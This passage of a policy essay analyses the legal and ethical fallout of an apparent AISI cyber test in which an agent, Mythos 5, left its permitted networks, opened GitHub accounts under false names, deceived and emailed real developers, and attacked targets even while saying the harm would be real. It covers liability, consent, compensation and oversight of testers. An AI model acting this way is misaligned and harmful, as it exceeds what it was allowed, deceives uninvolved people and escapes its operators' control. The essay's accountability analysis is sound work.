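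Evidence about what the agent understood does not solve this problem, because the Act has no rule that transfers a program's apparent beliefs to the person who started it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but also that it frequently attacked even when it said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. In a human, the first finding would suggest an honest mistake and the second would suggest guilty knowledge.

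A tester who repeated the July set-up now would be in a weaker legal position, because the risk is public knowledge. But the tester would still know only that an agent might attack somebody, not that it would, since most of the July runs stayed in scope. English courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so a tester who chose not to monitor a run for fear of what it would show would be taking a greater legal risk.

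*When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, a September opinion piece in TechRadar, argues that an AI system's autonomy does not make anyone immune from legal accountability. That is clearly right about an operator who tells an agent to hack a stranger, since the agent is then just a tool. It is less helpful in AISI's case, where nobody may have had the state of mind the offence requires.

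Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, discussed AISI's incident in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. He described agents acting beyond what their operators intended, but did not address whether anybody had broken the law or whether the people affected should get compensation. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, also reported the incident but did not analyse liability.

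### Civil claims and GitHub's terms

Civil law may be a better fit because a claimant would not need to prove that AISI intended an attack. A negligence claimant would have to show that AISI owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them damage. Narayan gave some support to the second point when he told Parliament that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Proving damage would be the obstacle, since courts rarely award negligence damages for annoyance or a few lost hours.

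Data protection law might be more useful. Because Mythos 5 researched and emailed two developers, AISI was arguably processing their personal data. UK law lets people claim compensation for distress if an organisation breaches its data protection duties, and it can protect people abroad when the organisation is in the UK. Whether AISI breached those duties would depend on details such as its legal basis for the processing and the precautions it took.

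GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, but AISI's August post does not list the terms they broke. GitHub's terms have long prohibited malware and accounts registered by bots. They allow automated accounts, but a human has to set up each one, accept the terms and take responsibility for its actions. The July agents opened accounts under false names, so GitHub had no such person to hold responsible.

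AISI could have registered an account in its own name for downloading tools. This would have kept the legitimate part of the test within GitHub's rules, but it would not have authorized the attacks.

Breaking a website's terms is mainly a contractual matter and not automatically a crime. But it is good evidence that the agents lacked permission, because GitHub lets the public use its service only on certain conditions.

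### What AISI owed the people involved

The maintainer, Demir and other GitHub users became part of an experiment without agreeing to it. Universities normally require an ethics review for research on people, and a study that deceives its participants usually needs special justification and must explain the deception to them afterwards. The July test might have passed such a review easily, because its plan did not involve people. Reviewers of agent tests should therefore ask whom the agent could contact, as well as whom the researchers intend to study.

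Open-source maintainers have objected to similar treatment before. In 2021, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Their conduct was worse than AISI's because they planned their deception and AISI did not, but the effect on a volunteer who has to review the code is much the same.

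**Prevention** is the most important duty, because nobody can consent to an experiment after it has happened. In response to the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for strong safeguards and live oversight from the outset, since detection after the fact would not be enough (uktech.news (2026)).

Out-Law reports that AISI briefed authorities, including the NCSC, on 28 July, the day it discovered the activity. AISI has not said what day it warned the two developers, who needed the warning more urgently. It would not have needed to finish investigating before telling them to leave the agent's files alone, and it could have sent the details later.

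AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind. Anyone affected should also be able to get a copy of what an agent sent them or wrote about them, so they can check their own computers and correct the public record. This matters particularly for Demir, because Mythos 5 publicly disputed his accurate warning.

AISI's August post does not mention compensation for the people affected. A reasonable minimum would be to pay them for their time, have a professional check any computer that might have run the malicious code, and publicly credit those who want it. For a handful of people, this would cost very little compared with AISI's annual budget. A voluntary scheme would also help them much more than a right to sue, since few people would take the British government to court over a few wasted hours, especially from abroad.

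The government has started planning for something similar. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister said that when agents cause serious incidents, government must be able to contain the risks and "support those affected" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). In September he had announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving agents.

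But the October plans concern cases where agents cause "serious harm". AISI has found no real-world harm from its incident, so Demir and the maintainer might not qualify for support. A better threshold for tests would be whether an agent attacked or deceived someone who had not consented. The tester chose to run the agent, so it should bear the cost of even a small intrusion.

### Live tests with consent

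There is a good case for some testing on real systems. AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders, and in a simulated internet, an AI model decides whether an attack works. The most direct way to find out whether an agent can breach a well-defended organisation is to have it attack one that has agreed to the test. Many organisations already pay human testers to attack them.

Some owners of real systems have already taken part in related work. According to Narayan, two British government pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 participating departments. Looking for flaws in code is much safer than attacking a system in use. But a department that has agreed to have its code checked might offer testers a copy of a working system with the personal data removed, and later perhaps the system itself, with its security staff on call.

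To study attacks like the one in July, AISI could also build its own target by setting up a private software project and paying programmers to maintain it. The programmers would agree in advance that an agent might try to deceive them, without knowing when. Their responses would be better evidence about social engineering than a simulated maintainer's. The project would have to be on a closed server, because a public one could attract people who had not consented.

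The main argument against live testing is that consent covers only the target, and an agent may go elsewhere. In the July test, some agents left the networks they were allowed to attack. A real organisation also cannot consent on behalf of its customers and suppliers. An attack on a working hospital system could interrupt patients' care even if the hospital had agreed to it, whereas a failed attack on a range wastes only some computing time.

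Live testing also adds little evidence about whether a model would attack outsiders. AISI's simulations have already shown that several models sometimes try, without putting any outsiders at risk.

Live tests therefore seem justified when simulations cannot answer an important question and everyone directly targeted has agreed. The network should still confine the agent to the consenting target, and staff on both sides should be able to stop the test. Exposing people who have not agreed is much harder to justify, even if the results would be useful, because those people would bear a risk someone else chose for them.

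### Who oversees a government tester

Laws on reporting AI incidents have mostly applied to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. AISI tests models but does not develop them, so neither duty would apply to it.

The July incident might not have been reportable in California even if a developer had run the test, because nobody was injured and Mythos 5 deceived strangers rather than its developer. The state's definition of a reportable incident focuses on death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their own developer.

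The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists AISI as the deployer in the July incident. Although this is not a legal finding, it suggests that a reporting duty would be better based on who runs the agent. That organisation has the records and can stop the agent, so it should have to report any of the agent's actions that affect outsiders, whether or not it built the model.

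Parliament, too, has paid more attention to developers than to AISI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate. She did not ask about AISI's incident, which had been public for a month. Narayan covered that incident in his statement three days later but did not describe any reporting requirements.

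In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report near misses. AISI's incident would be a good example, but the bill is mainly about essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and a reporting duty limited to those services would not cover a research test.

Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government then proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She criticises how broad these powers are and how little time Parliament had to examine them, and warns that regulation could delay Britain's access to the foreign models it depends on. As she describes it, the clause applies to companies, so it would not give anyone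 new oversight of AISI.

The government's general approach to regulation leaves the same gap. In July 2025, it answered a parliamentary question about giving AISI statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). A health regulator can oversee a medical chatbot, but a hacking test has no customers and belongs to no particular industry, so it is unclear which regulator would be responsible. The Information Commissioner could look into the use of personal data, but that is only a small part of what went wrong.

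Narayan argues that Britain needs its own testers because it cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their products. In August, AISI published a detailed account of its own mistakes within a week, which supports this argument. But by the same reasoning, AISI should not be the only judge of whether its tests are safe.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because the state had been unable to enforce its child labour laws. The comparison supports giving the state technical expertise, but AISI also runs some of the riskiest tests itself, while the inspectors did not run mills.

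METR's planned review is a useful start, but AISI chose METR and has been negotiating the scope with it. METR also tests models with reduced safeguards, so stricter rules for testers could affect its own work. The NCSC has the expertise, but it helped AISI design its new controls and would partly be reviewing its own advice. A standing investigator outside AISI's management would be more independent, but it would need access to AISI's records and the right to publish its findings, much as air accident investigators have.

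On 12 October, AISI published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", which sets out its view of emerging challenges for organisations building the most advanced models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as technical guidance on gaps that appear when developers train and evaluate models. Narayan called it an "initial view" of areas where the government wants progress, so it is closer to a list of priorities than to binding rules.

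AISI's recent experience makes it well placed to advise developers on evaluation, but they could fairly ask whether it holds itself to the standards it recommends. For each high-risk test, AISI could publish who authorised it, which outside systems the agents could reach, and how a member of the public could report a problem. It could delay publishing details that might reveal the test to the models, but the reporting contact should be available before the first run.
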